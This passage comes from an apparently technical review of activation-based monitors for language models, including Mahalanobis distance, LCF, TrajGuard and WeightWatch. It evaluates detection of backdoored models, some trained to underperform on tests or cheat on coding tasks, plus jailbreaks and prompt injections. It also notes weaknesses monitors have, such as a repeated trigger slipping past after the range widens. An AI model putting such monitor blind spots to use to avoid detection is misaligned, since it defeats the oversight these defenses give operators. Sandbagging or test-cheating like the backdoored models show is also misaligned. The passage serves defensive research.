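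The full Mahalanobis distance is more informative than the diagonal version when coordinates vary together. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so they nearly always rise and fall together. Raising both by 1 gives a full Mahalanobis distance of about 1. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives about 14, because normal activations almost never move that way. The diagonal version gives 1.4 in both cases.

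In one comparison by Ganguly and colleagues, ordinary distance from the mean separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.944. Mahalanobis distance can also be applied to the difference between two layers' activations.

### Estimating the covariance from few examples

The full covariance matrix of a 4,096-number activation has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Min and colleagues used 200 calibration prompts, whose activations can vary in at most 199 directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,897 directions is zero, so the distance formula would divide by zero. Even with more examples than dimensions, estimates of the smallest variances tend to be too low, which makes new normal prompts look anomalous.

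Shrinkage fixes this by blending the sample covariance *C* with a simpler matrix:

Σ = (1 − α)*C* + α*vI*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, *v* is the average variance across coordinates, and α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, every direction has the same variance and the score ranks prompts by ordinary distance. A related fix, ridge regularization, adds a small constant λ to every variance. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) uses λ = 0.0001.

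The amount of shrinkage can affect which anomalies the monitor catches. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 0.01, suppose the calibration sample happens to show no variation in the second coordinate. A move of 1 along that coordinate should count as 10 standard deviations. With α = 0.1, the second variance becomes 5 and the move counts as only 0.45, which hides a real anomaly. With a ridge of 0.0001, the move counts as 100, so small deviations are exaggerated. An operator can compare settings by their false alarms on fresh normal prompts, but needs examples of attacks to learn which setting catches the most.

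### Unfamiliar topics and sources

Barkley and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on distribution shift, the target that suits it best. They averaged the activations of all tokens in a text, fitted the mean and covariance on unlabelled in-domain training texts, and scored new texts. They used three sizes of Qwen3 and an older language model, BERT. In one test, CLINC150, the texts are short requests to a virtual assistant, and the detector has to pick out those outside the assistant's range. In the other, film-review sentences from the SST dataset are the normal set, and text from other collections is the shift.

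| Model | AUROC, out-of-range requests | AUROC, text from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.903 | 0.951 |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that stronger models make simple detectors more effective. The results on assistant requests support this, as does a harder image test in which a larger vision model raised the average AUROC from 0.71 to 0.89. But on the film reviews, BERT did better than any Qwen3 model. There is stronger evidence that simple detectors work about as well as complex ones. With Qwen3 4B, a detector that trains a small diffusion model on the same activations scored 0.900 and 0.949, almost the same as Mahalanobis distance.

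These are good results for a formula that needs no labels, but the tests contain no attacks, and the study doesn't give false positive rates. Averaging over tokens could also make the score depend on text length. If the chosen layer still has massive activations, the first token contributes more to the average in a short text than in a long one.

The study also scored partial requests with the diffusion-based detector, averaging over the tokens so far. Early scores were unstable because they averaged only a few tokens. A monitor that acts before the end of a prompt would need to allow for this, for example by ignoring the first few scores. *TrajGuard* (2026) extends the idea to generation and plots Mahalanobis distance as four chat models produce jailbroken answers. It presents the plots as qualitative evidence and reports no detection or false alarm rates for the distance.

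### *Trust the Typical*

Ganguly and colleagues test whether a detector trained only on safe text can catch harmful text. Their system, T3, passes each prompt through three separate text encoders and compares the results with a reference set of harmless prompts. The main experiments use about 40,000 prompts from public instruction datasets. T3 does not read the guarded model's activations, so, like CurvaLID, it can't detect a backdoor that changes only the model's internal response.

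For each of three encoders, T3 computes four numbers from nearest neighbors. "Precision" and "density" measure whether the new prompt falls within the neighborhoods of reference prompts, and within how many. "Recall" and "coverage" are based on how many reference prompts fall within a neighborhood around the new prompt that is just large enough to contain a fixed number of other *test* prompts. A density model fitted on safe prompts turns the twelve numbers into a score.

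The paper also tests plain Mahalanobis distance on encoder vectors. The table compares it with the T3 variant that uses a one-class support vector machine. The last column gives the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

| Harmful test set | Mahalanobis AUROC | T3 AUROC | T3 false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive posts | 0.726 | 0.994 | 2.0% |
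| Civil Comments, toxic comments | 0.623 | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench, harmful requests | 0.272 | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.536 | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.415 | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.224 | 0.759 | 68.0% |
| BeaverTails | 0.252 | 0.608 | 87.6% |

Plain Mahalanobis distance flagged more than 95% of safe prompts on every test set at this detection rate. On several test sets, its AUROC was far below 0.5, so harmful requests were usually *closer* to the normal mean than harmless ones. This is probably because the harmful requests are short, plain English sentences, while the harmless set mixes many topics and formats. The same paper reports 0.944 for toxic text using the same formula, so the result depends heavily on which texts are compared.

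T3 does much better, but its strongest results don't apply to single requests, because recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test batch. On four datasets, the version with only precision and density had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97 and false positive rates of 21% to 35%. Adding recall and coverage cut the false positive rates to between 0.1% and 1.6%.

The improvement probably occurs because harmful test prompts are one another's neighbors, which keeps their neighborhoods small and away from the safe reference prompts. If a batch contains one attack among ordinary requests, the attack's neighborhood must be large enough to reach those requests, so it includes about as many reference prompts as a normal request's neighborhood would. If the ordinary requests come from the same distribution as the reference set, the expected number is the same wherever the attack lies, so recall and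 coverage don't help find it.

Differences in subject matter or style may also explain some of T3's success. It reached an AUROC above 0.99 on harmful coding prompts, but the harmless prompts were general instructions, so it could have succeeded by recognizing code. It also scored 0.98 on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a student's questions. That test had only 46 attacks, and its harmless prompts came from a general instruction dataset. Harmless student questions would have made a better comparison.

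OR-Bench is a fairer test because its harmless prompts resemble ones that models wrongly refuse. Calibrated on 3,500 of these prompts, T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93. It flagged 22% to 25% of harmless prompts while catching 95% of toxic ones. On pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, which often differ by only a few words, neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance.

### Alice and Bob

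In the datasets of Johnston and colleagues, by contrast, the prompts look ordinary and only the rule that the model follows changes. The models learned to answer correctly for "Alice" and by a faulty rule for "Bob". A detector fitted on Alice examples has to identify the Bob examples.

In an earlier version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by detecting that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. They fitted detectors on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each kind. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, this change made detection easier only on modular addition and often made it much harder on other tasks, so some of the earlier success had evidently come from detecting a name.

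The features compared include activations and attribution, which estimates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if an attention head's output were replaced by a substitute such as its average. Among the scoring rules, local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a new point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbors. Quantum entropy also uses pooled, unlabelled test data to find directions with unusually high variance. The table gives AUROC averaged over tasks.

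| Feature and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Activations, quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The scoring rule mattered less than the task. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor on activations had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation with attribution was 0.60, so attribution may add some information, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the average AUROC.

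Detection worked best on arithmetic. On other tasks, the detectors averaged 0.80 on Mistral for which hemisphere a city is in, 0.74 for whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for science questions and 0.49 for sentiment. The science result is hard to interpret because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so normal test questions also differed sharply from the calibration set.

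Two results suggest that the detectors responded to Bob's name or the mode it triggered, and not specifically to wrong answers. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 0.790 where they differ. On modular addition, Mistral had not properly learned Bob's rule, so its behavior barely changed, but the detectors still averaged 0.88.

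The opposite failure is more worrying for safety. In a follow-up on Llama, EleutherAI found that all its methods did poorly on the non-arithmetic tasks. Llama hadn't learned to behave differently for the two characters on science questions, sentence pairs or hemispheres, so there was little to detect on those tasks. It had learned to do so on sentiment and city populations, but detection was still close to chance. Sentiment is the clearer failure, because the population questions had the same imbalance in correct answers as the science questions. Attribution did substantially better than activations on sentiment, so the model's computation contained some sign of the change. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

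### Why changed behavior can look normal

For example, take the activation with variances of 100 and 0.01, and suppose the model answers "yes" when the first coordinate is positive and "no" when it is negative. Moving that coordinate from 5 to −5 reverses the answer. Both values are half a standard deviation from a mean of zero, so the Mahalanobis distance doesn't change. Normal inputs produce both answers, and the distance doesn't depend on which is right for this input.

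A second difficulty is that, in high dimensions, a large shift in one direction can be hard to detect among the ordinary variation in all the others. If normal activations have 1,024 independent coordinates with variance 1, and a backdoor shifts them by five standard deviations along one fixed direction, a trained probe that has learned this direction separates normal from backdoored activations almost perfectly. Squared Mahalanobis distance sums squared deviations over all directions, so the shift raises its average from 1,024 to 1,049, while its standard deviation on normal inputs is about 45. The resulting AUROC is only about 0.65.

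EleutherAI measured a similar effect with the ratio

*S* = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

*S* is the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance of both groups together. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when *S* was below 0.01 and that few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the example with 1,024 coordinates, *S* is about 0.024. Llama's groups were closer together than Mistral's. The separation in activations was only weakly related to the separation in the models' output scores, with an *R*² of 0.09.

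An operator can't calculate *S* in advance for an unknown backdoor, because the calculation requires examples of the bad behavior. A low false alarm rate on normal prompts therefore doesn't show that the monitor would catch such a backdoor.

### SafetyNet and backdoor triggers

In *SafetyNet*, Chaudhary and Barez (2025) report much better results on backdoors. They used a Llama-2 7B model that produces harmful text after a rare trigger phrase and a Llama-3 8B model that does so after the word "DEPLOYMENT". They fitted several outlier detectors to the last token's activation at layer 9, using only normal examples. Mahalanobis distance had an "accuracy" of 100% on both models.

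But accuracy here means the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags. It doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 100%. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.63 on Llama-2 and 0.89 on Llama-3. A detector that catches every triggered input while flagging a share *f* of normal inputs must have an AUROC of at least 1 − *f*, so at the thresholds that gave 100%, Mahalanobis distance must have flagged at least 37% of normal inputs on Llama-2 and 11% on Llama-3.

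Combining the detectors doesn't solve the problem. The combined system raises an alarm if any one detector does, which increases both detections and false alarms. It caught every triggered input, but its AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.66 imply false positive rates of at least 13% and 34%.

The AUROC of 0.89 on Llama-3 is still some evidence that a trigger can move activations away from normal. The evidence would be stronger with a control in which harmless prompts contain an equally rare word that triggers nothing, since a detector might be detecting the rare word and not the backdoor.

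## Differences between layers and between models

An activation at layer 20 contains everything that the first 20 layers added to the residual stream, so ordinary variation from earlier layers can hide a small anomaly that layer 20 introduces. Subtracting the layer 19 activation leaves only what layer 20 added. Suppose one coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 across normal prompts, but the amount that layer 20 adds to it has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If a backdoor makes layer 20 add an extra 1, the activation shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, while the difference between the layers shifts by 10. Activations can also be subtracted between two models. If a suspect model and a clean one have nearly identical activations on ordinary prompts, a prompt on which they diverge may have triggered something that only the suspect model learned.

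### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

The idea behind LCF is that activations change smoothly from layer to layer on clean prompts, and that an attack redirects the computation and causes unusual jumps. Min and colleagues start by subtracting the last token's activations at adjacent layers:

δ_ℓ = *h*_(ℓ+1) − *h*_ℓ

They then score each difference by its diagonal Mahalanobis distance from normal, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every coordinate on 200 clean prompts:

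*s*_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖

Typical scores vary between layers, so the next step subtracts each layer's average clean score and divides by its standard deviation. The results form a vector *z* with one entry per layer. A second Mahalanobis distance combines them:

*D* = √(*z*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *z*)

Here Σ is the covariance of the layer scores on clean prompts. LCF estimates it with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard method that chooses the amount of shrinkage from the data. Two hundred examples give a much better estimate of Σ than they would of the covariance of raw activations, because Σ has only 28 to 48 rows, one per layer, instead of thousands. LCF raises an alarm if *D* exceeds the 90th percentile of its values on clean prompts.

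Suppose a toy model has three layers and two numbers per activation. For one prompt, the last token's vector starts at (1, 2) and becomes (3, 3), (4, 3.6) and (7, 2.6) after layers 1, 2 and 3. The calibration values in the second and third columns below are invented.

| Difference | Normal mean | Normal spread | Deviation divided by spread | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 |
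| (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) | (0, 3) | 3 |
| (3, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0.3) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Layer 2 has the smallest deviation of the three, 0.6, but the highest score, because that coordinate hardly varies on clean prompts. If clean scores have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.75 at every layer, *z* is (−0.27, 2.4, −0.27). If the scores of layers 1 and 2 also have a correlation of 0.5 and layer 3 is independent of both, *D* is 2.95, and the prompt raises an alarm at a threshold of 2.5.

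If layer 1 had also scored 3, *D* would have been slightly lower, at 2.78, because those two layers often rise together. If the layers had been uncorrelated, *D* would have been 3.40. The covariance step combines deviations across layers, but a shared rise adds less to *D* when the layers are positively correlated. This qualifies the claim by Min and colleagues that the step catches anomalies spread across correlated layers. Because the formula squares deviations, a layer that changes the activation *less* than usual also raises *D*.

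### Results on 56 backdoored models

Min and colleagues fine-tuned four open-weight models with two kinds of backdoor, one that makes the model insult the user and one that makes it refuse ordinary requests. Each kind of backdoor came in seven versions with different triggers, including an inserted word, an opening phrase such as "Current year: 2024", several scattered words, and a rewrite of the whole prompt in archaic English. LCF calibrates on the backdoored model itself, so the operator doesn't need a clean copy.

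The table gives average attack success, which with LCF means the share of triggered prompts that get past the monitor.

| Model | Layers | No monitor | LCF, corrupted model excluded | LCF, all 14 backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 99.9% | none excluded | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 99.6% | none excluded | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 97.6% | 4.2% | 9.4% |

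The two excluded models both have the insult backdoor with a trigger chosen at random from several words. They insult users on clean prompts too, so their clean and triggered activations nearly overlap, and LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Leaving them out is defensible, because LCF assumes a backdoor that stays hidden until triggered, and an operator would probably notice a chatbot that insults people unprompted. But the same recipe produced a working hidden backdoor in the other two models, where LCF missed 7% and 0% of triggered prompts, so any summary of the results should give the averages both with and without the excluded models.

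The excluded models also provide some evidence that LCF detects more than odd words in the prompt. Their triggered prompts contained such words, yet LCF flagged only about 22% of them, not far above its false alarm rate. On models where the trigger changed the behavior, LCF usually flagged nearly all triggered prompts. This comparison isn't a proper control, because frequent insults may have distorted the calibration, and it doesn't cover the archaic rewrites. Running the same triggered prompts through an unmodified model would be a better test.

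LCF's worst results on the remaining models were for refusal backdoors on Llama-3, where it missed 30% of prompts with scattered trigger words and 12% with a single trigger word. A monitor that used only the third-from-last layer missed 0.5% and 1% of these prompts, respectively. But on another Llama-3 backdoor, the single-layer monitor missed 41.5% of prompts, while LCF missed 5.5%. On one Qwen2.5-7B backdoor, the single-layer monitor missed 70% and LCF missed none. Its average miss rate across all 14 backdoors was 9.7% on Llama-3, 14.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, 0.1% on Gemma-2 and 8.2% on Qwen2.5-14B. Combining all layers, as LCF does, can therefore weaken a strong signal from one layer, but it helps an operator who doesn't know which layer to monitor.

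### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

For these tests, Min and colleagues ran LCF on the original models, without backdoors. LCF flagged at least 92% of the DAN prompts on every model. GCG attacks, which append gibberish chosen by an optimizer, were harder to detect. LCF flagged 65.5% of them on Llama-3, 84.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 99% on the other two models. It flagged 62% of softer role-play prompts on Llama-3 and at least 94% on the other three.

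The monitor flagged 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama-3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. The larger model's looser threshold does not fully explain this gap, because AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, also differed (0.65 and 0.94). The smaller Qwen model reached an AUROC of 0.81, which suggests that size helps, though one pair of models is weak evidence. Harmless role-play might also look unusual compared with the calibration prompts, which were general instructions.

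The prompt injection tests used 100 emails and 100 coding questions. Each had a clean version, a version with an inserted text instruction (such as a demand to answer in cipher), and a version with inserted malicious code. LCF calibrated on 80 clean examples from the same setting and tested on the other 20, rotating until it had tested all 100. It detected every text injection on all four models in both settings.

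It also caught all the malicious code inserted into emails. In coding questions, where code is normal, it caught 43% on Llama-3, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one miss on Llama-3, a question about a Python error scored 4.24, below the threshold of 5.57. Inserting code that opens a remote shell lowered the score to 3.65, making the prompt look slightly more normal.

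The perfect score on text injections could have other causes. Injected prompts are longer than clean ones, but Min and colleagues found that longer insertions raised the score less in all eight combinations of model and setting. That rules out a steady rise with length, but inserting any text might still make the score jump. A better control would insert harmless text of the same length. The published examples also mark the payload with a label such as "ASSISTANT INSTRUCTION", which real attackers can omit. The label can't be the whole explanation, because the code injections that LCF missed on Llama-3 had it too.

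### Depth of the signal

Min and colleagues scored triggered and clean prompts with one layer at a time to find where in the network each threat can be detected. The table gives the average AUROC for backdoors in each third of the network.

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third | Backdoors with best layer in last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 4 of 14 |
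| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 9 of 14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 11 of 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 of 14 |

GCG and DAN prompts produced their largest deviations in roughly the first six layers, softer role-play in layers 3 to 12, and plainly worded harmful requests in layers 12 to 23. Plausibly, early layers respond to strange strings and middle layers to meaning, while a backdoor shows most clearly where the model's output is determined. The weak results for backdoors in the first third of layers also suggest that LCF does not mainly detect odd trigger words in those tests.

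Min and colleagues associate prompt injections with shifts in the middle layers, but in four of their eight text-injection tests, the largest shift was in the last third of the network. They call the overall pattern preliminary. It supports monitoring every layer, but an operator shouldn't infer the type of attack from which layer triggered the alarm.

### Why differences, and what they miss

Min and colleagues compared 16 candidate signals for detecting backdoors in Llama-3, including norms, attention entropy, cosine similarity and the rank of tokens under the logit lens. Scaled layer differences best separated triggered prompts from clean ones, with an average Cohen's *d* of 2.20. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, 2.20 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.94.

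This is useful evidence that simpler statistics leave information unused, but it covers one model and one kind of threat. The alternatives the study names do not include Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations, so some of the advantage may come from scaling each coordinate, with or without the subtraction.

LCF did not detect false answers. On 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, which test for error rather than deception, its AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.57 on Llama-3, 0.58 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 on Gemma-2. These questions contain no trigger or strange framing, so LCF has little to detect in the prompt. On Llama-3, scores varied more from layer to layer when the answer was wrong. This effect was borderline on Qwen2.5-7B and absent on Gemma-2. Min and colleagues suggest building a statistic that measures the spread across layers.

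### Following the answer with *TrajGuard*

LCF finishes before the model writes anything, but *TrajGuard* follows activations during generation, on the theory that a disguised request becomes easier to recognize once the model starts to answer it. At the end of the prompt, the activations of jailbreaks often overlap with those of benign requests, but they drift toward those of openly malicious instructions as the answer proceeds. The average trajectory crossed the danger threshold almost immediately in Vicuna 7B and after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2 7B.

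For each new token, *TrajGuard* measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to a benign center, *d*_B, and to a malicious center, *d*_M. Its raw score is

*r* = *d*_B − *d*_M

A high score means the activation is closer to the malicious examples. The system averages this score over eight layers and a window of eight tokens, discarding extremes, and then blends the result with its previous value. If the smoothed score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses generation and passes the prompt and partial answer to a language model, which in the main tests is the guarded model itself. If that model classifies the text as safe, the system resets the score and continues the answer.

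The paper calls this "training-free", but the two centers come from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions. If both groups had the same covariance Σ, the squared terms would cancel and leave

*r* = 2(μ_M − μ_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *h* + constant

That is a linear probe whose weights come from a formula. The actual system gives each group its own covariance, so its decision boundary is curved, but it still depends on labelled examples.

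Across 12 kinds of jailbreak, average attack success fell from 52% to 2% on Llama-2 7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 75% to 5% on Vicuna 7B and from 75% to 10% on Mistral 7B. Attacks that encode the request in a cipher fell only from 16% to 10% and from 20% to 14% on the two Llama models, although they should suit the method because the model has to decode the request before it can answer. With about 100 harmful behaviors in the test, those smaller drops could be chance.

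Without the second-stage judge, the false alarm rate rises from 1% to 18.4%. A version that drops the activation score and calls the judge every 40 tokens keeps the rate at 1% but adds about 750 milliseconds per answer, compared with 190 for the full system, so the activation score saves time. This comparison doesn't include attack success, so it is unclear whether the score also catches jailbreaks that regular calls to the judge would miss.

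A user might see more or less of a harmful answer before detection, depending on the attack. Detection came after 18 to 33 tokens for seven of the 12 attacks and after 86 for DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested stories.

### Building a clean reference model

The most direct comparison for detecting a backdoor is with a model that doesn't have one. CleanGen, an earlier defense that Min and colleagues compared with LCF, runs a trusted clean model alongside the suspect model and compares their next-token probabilities. It cut attack success to 1.3% on Llama-3, better than LCF's 4.2%, but to only 3.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and 12.3% on Gemma-2. It also doubles the memory needed, and people who download a fine-tuned model rarely have a clean version of it.

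Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make an approximate twin. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary chat prompts. Training minimizes the average over prompts of

Σ_ℓ ‖*h*_ℓ(reference) − *h*_ℓ(suspect)‖²

The training prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal computation without its hidden behavior. For each test prompt, the main score is the sum over all layers of 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two models' last-token activations. The score is close to zero when the models agree.

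The method separated triggered prompts from benign ones on all eight backdoored models in the study. The *z*-scores below measure how many standard deviations a prompt scores above the average benign prompt. Near-misses are prompts that resemble the trigger without activating the backdoor.

| Backdoor | Trigger | Trigger *z* | Near-miss *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR-5 | Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205.1 | 33.2 |
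| Harry Potter | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | A memorized suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | A memorized suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Sleeper agent | A deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Sexist replies | Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic exploitation | Disclosure of acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant | Federal employee asking for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 |

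The high near-miss scores would be a problem for a runtime alarm. On six of the eight models, the average near-miss score is above 1.645, the cutoff for the top 5% of a normal distribution. But high near-miss scores help an auditor, who doesn't know the trigger and has to search for prompts similar to it. On the Harry Potter model, ordinary prompts about the books scored 6.1 and prompts about obsession with another franchise scored 2.7, though neither activates the backdoor.

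To simulate an audit, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score. On a measure of ranking quality that equals 1 when the most relevant groups come first, the rankings for the eight models got between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The test is somewhat easy because they deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The approach also helps less with a memorized suffix, which has no related topics that an auditor might find by chance.

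They found strong signals in a model trained to underperform on tests (*z* = 26.3) and in one trained to cheat on coding tasks (*z* = 22.5). The second signal may not reflect cheating, since that model's later training was almost entirely about graded tasks and could have changed its activations on such tasks without any cheating. Political censorship was harder to detect, with *z*-scores of 5.0 for Qwen2.5 and 0.9 for DeepSeek.

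The auditor needs the suspect's activations, a clean anchor, a set of ordinary prompts and one fine-tuning run per suspect. The result is a ranking of prompts for a person to read. Using the score at runtime would also require running every request through both models, and the study doesn't test the score as an alarm on individual requests.

### Directions from the weights

In the previous section's example with 1,024 coordinates, Mahalanobis distance barely detected a backdoor that a probe separated almost perfectly, because the probe knew which direction to check. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for such directions without any examples of the attack. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts the base model's weight matrices from those of the fine-tuned model. For an input activation *a*, the difference Δ*W* changes a matrix's output by

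Δ*W*·*a* = Σᵢ σᵢ *u*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ·*a*)

The singular value decomposition splits the change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix into separate parts, ordered from largest to smallest. Part *i* takes the input's component along *v*ᵢ, scales it by σᵢ, and adds the result to the output along *u*ᵢ. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a trigger, one of the largest parts may produce that reaction.

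WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer, one in the attention step and one in the feed-forward step. During ordinary traffic, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It then flags a later request if any token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

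After *n* − 1 normal samples, a new normal sample has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum and a 1/*n* chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most 2*t*/*n*. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 samples, the bound is 4%. Zhong and Raghunathan measured less than 1% on their chat data, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same samples.

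Zhong and Raghunathan report that the method flags 93% to 100% of backdoor uses, and eight of the nine setups in their results fall in that range. In the ninth, a lightly fine-tuned model with several alternative triggers, the method flagged 27% of prompts before the answer began and 67% by the end. They suggest that two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the calibration traffic. Retraining with rarer words raised the rate before the answer to 53%, but the rate by the end rose only to 70%, so common words explain just part of the failure.

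The most relevant comparison for summary statistics uses five models that attackers backdoored by poisoning their human-feedback training. The simpler alternative is the norm of the difference between the two models' activations, with the threshold set to give a 2% false-alarm rate.

| Model | WeightWatch | Norm of the activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 96.5% |
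| trojan3 | 100% | 11.5% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 19.8% |

Both methods use the base model, but the norm combines every change into one number, and ordinary effects of fine-tuning can hide the backdoor. WeightWatch checks each major change separately, and its detection rate hardly varies across the five models.

The method detects what fine-tuning changed, whether or not the change is malicious. On models that researchers had trained to forget certain topics, it flagged 36% to 95% of conversations about those topics. There is no particular reason to expect it to catch a jailbreak that exploits a weakness already present in the base model. The calibration traffic has to be free of triggers, because a single triggered request can widen the normal range enough to hide later ones. The published procedure also widens the range after each alarm, so a repeated trigger could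 pass the second time unless the operator changes that rule.

WeightWatch needs the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model during setup. After that, it reads only the fine-tuned model's activations, so it doesn't have to run the base model on every request. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried taking directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, for cases where the base model isn't available. With this version, detection was perfect on some models and close to chance on others.

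## Anisotropy and effective rank

WeightWatch checks for movement along particular directions. A simpler kind of statistic measures how evenly activations spread over all directions, and it needs neither a second model nor the weights. It could plausibly help detect deception, because a deceptive model may have to represent both the truth and the false statement it outputs. Its activations might then use more directions than those of a model that is simply mistaken. The main evidence for this comes from one set of experiments on small models, and much of it depends on how the statistic responds to longer prompts.

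### Measures of spread

The activations of a prompt's tokens form a matrix with one row per token. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value σ, which measures how far the rows extend along it. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the rows' squared lengths.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) defines anisotropy as the expected cosine similarity between two randomly chosen tokens. For one prompt, that is the average over all pairs of

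cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) = *h*ᵢ·*h*ⱼ / (‖*h*ᵢ‖ ‖*h*ⱼ‖)

A value near 1 means the token activations all point in nearly the same direction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) instead uses σ₁²/Σσᵢ², the strongest direction's share of the sum of squared singular values.

Other measures count directions. The participation ratio is

PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴

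The participation ratio equals *D* if *D* directions have equal singular values and the rest have zero. Adding a very weak direction raises the matrix's ordinary rank by 1 but hardly changes the participation ratio.

Entropy-based effective rank first turns the singular values into shares, *p*ᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ, and then computes

exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Residual rank, the statistic that Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, uses to detect lies, is the share of the singular values outside the top *k*:

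RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ*ₖ*)/Σσᵢ

If four tokens have activations of length 1 that are all perpendicular to one another, the singular values of their activation matrix are (1, 1, 1, 1). Adding the same vector, of length √2 and perpendicular to all four, to every activation gives each one a squared length of 3 and each pair a dot product of 2, so the singular values become (3, 1, 1, 1). The table shows how this dominant direction changes each statistic, along with the effects of subtracting the mean and of making one of the original activations 100 times longer.

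| Statistic | Original tokens | Shared vector added | Shared vector added, mean subtracted | One original token 100 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 100, 1, 1, 1 |
| Mean cosine similarity | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Share of strongest direction | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.71 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Effective rank | 4 | 3.46 | 3 | 1.18 |
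| Residual rank, *k* = 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.03 |

The shared vector cuts the participation ratio by more than half but lowers the effective rank only from 4 to 3.46, because the participation ratio squares the singular values, which gives the largest one more weight. Some authors also compute effective rank from squared values. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), for example, uses each direction's share of the variance, which would give 2.31 here.

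### Centering, the first token and prompt length

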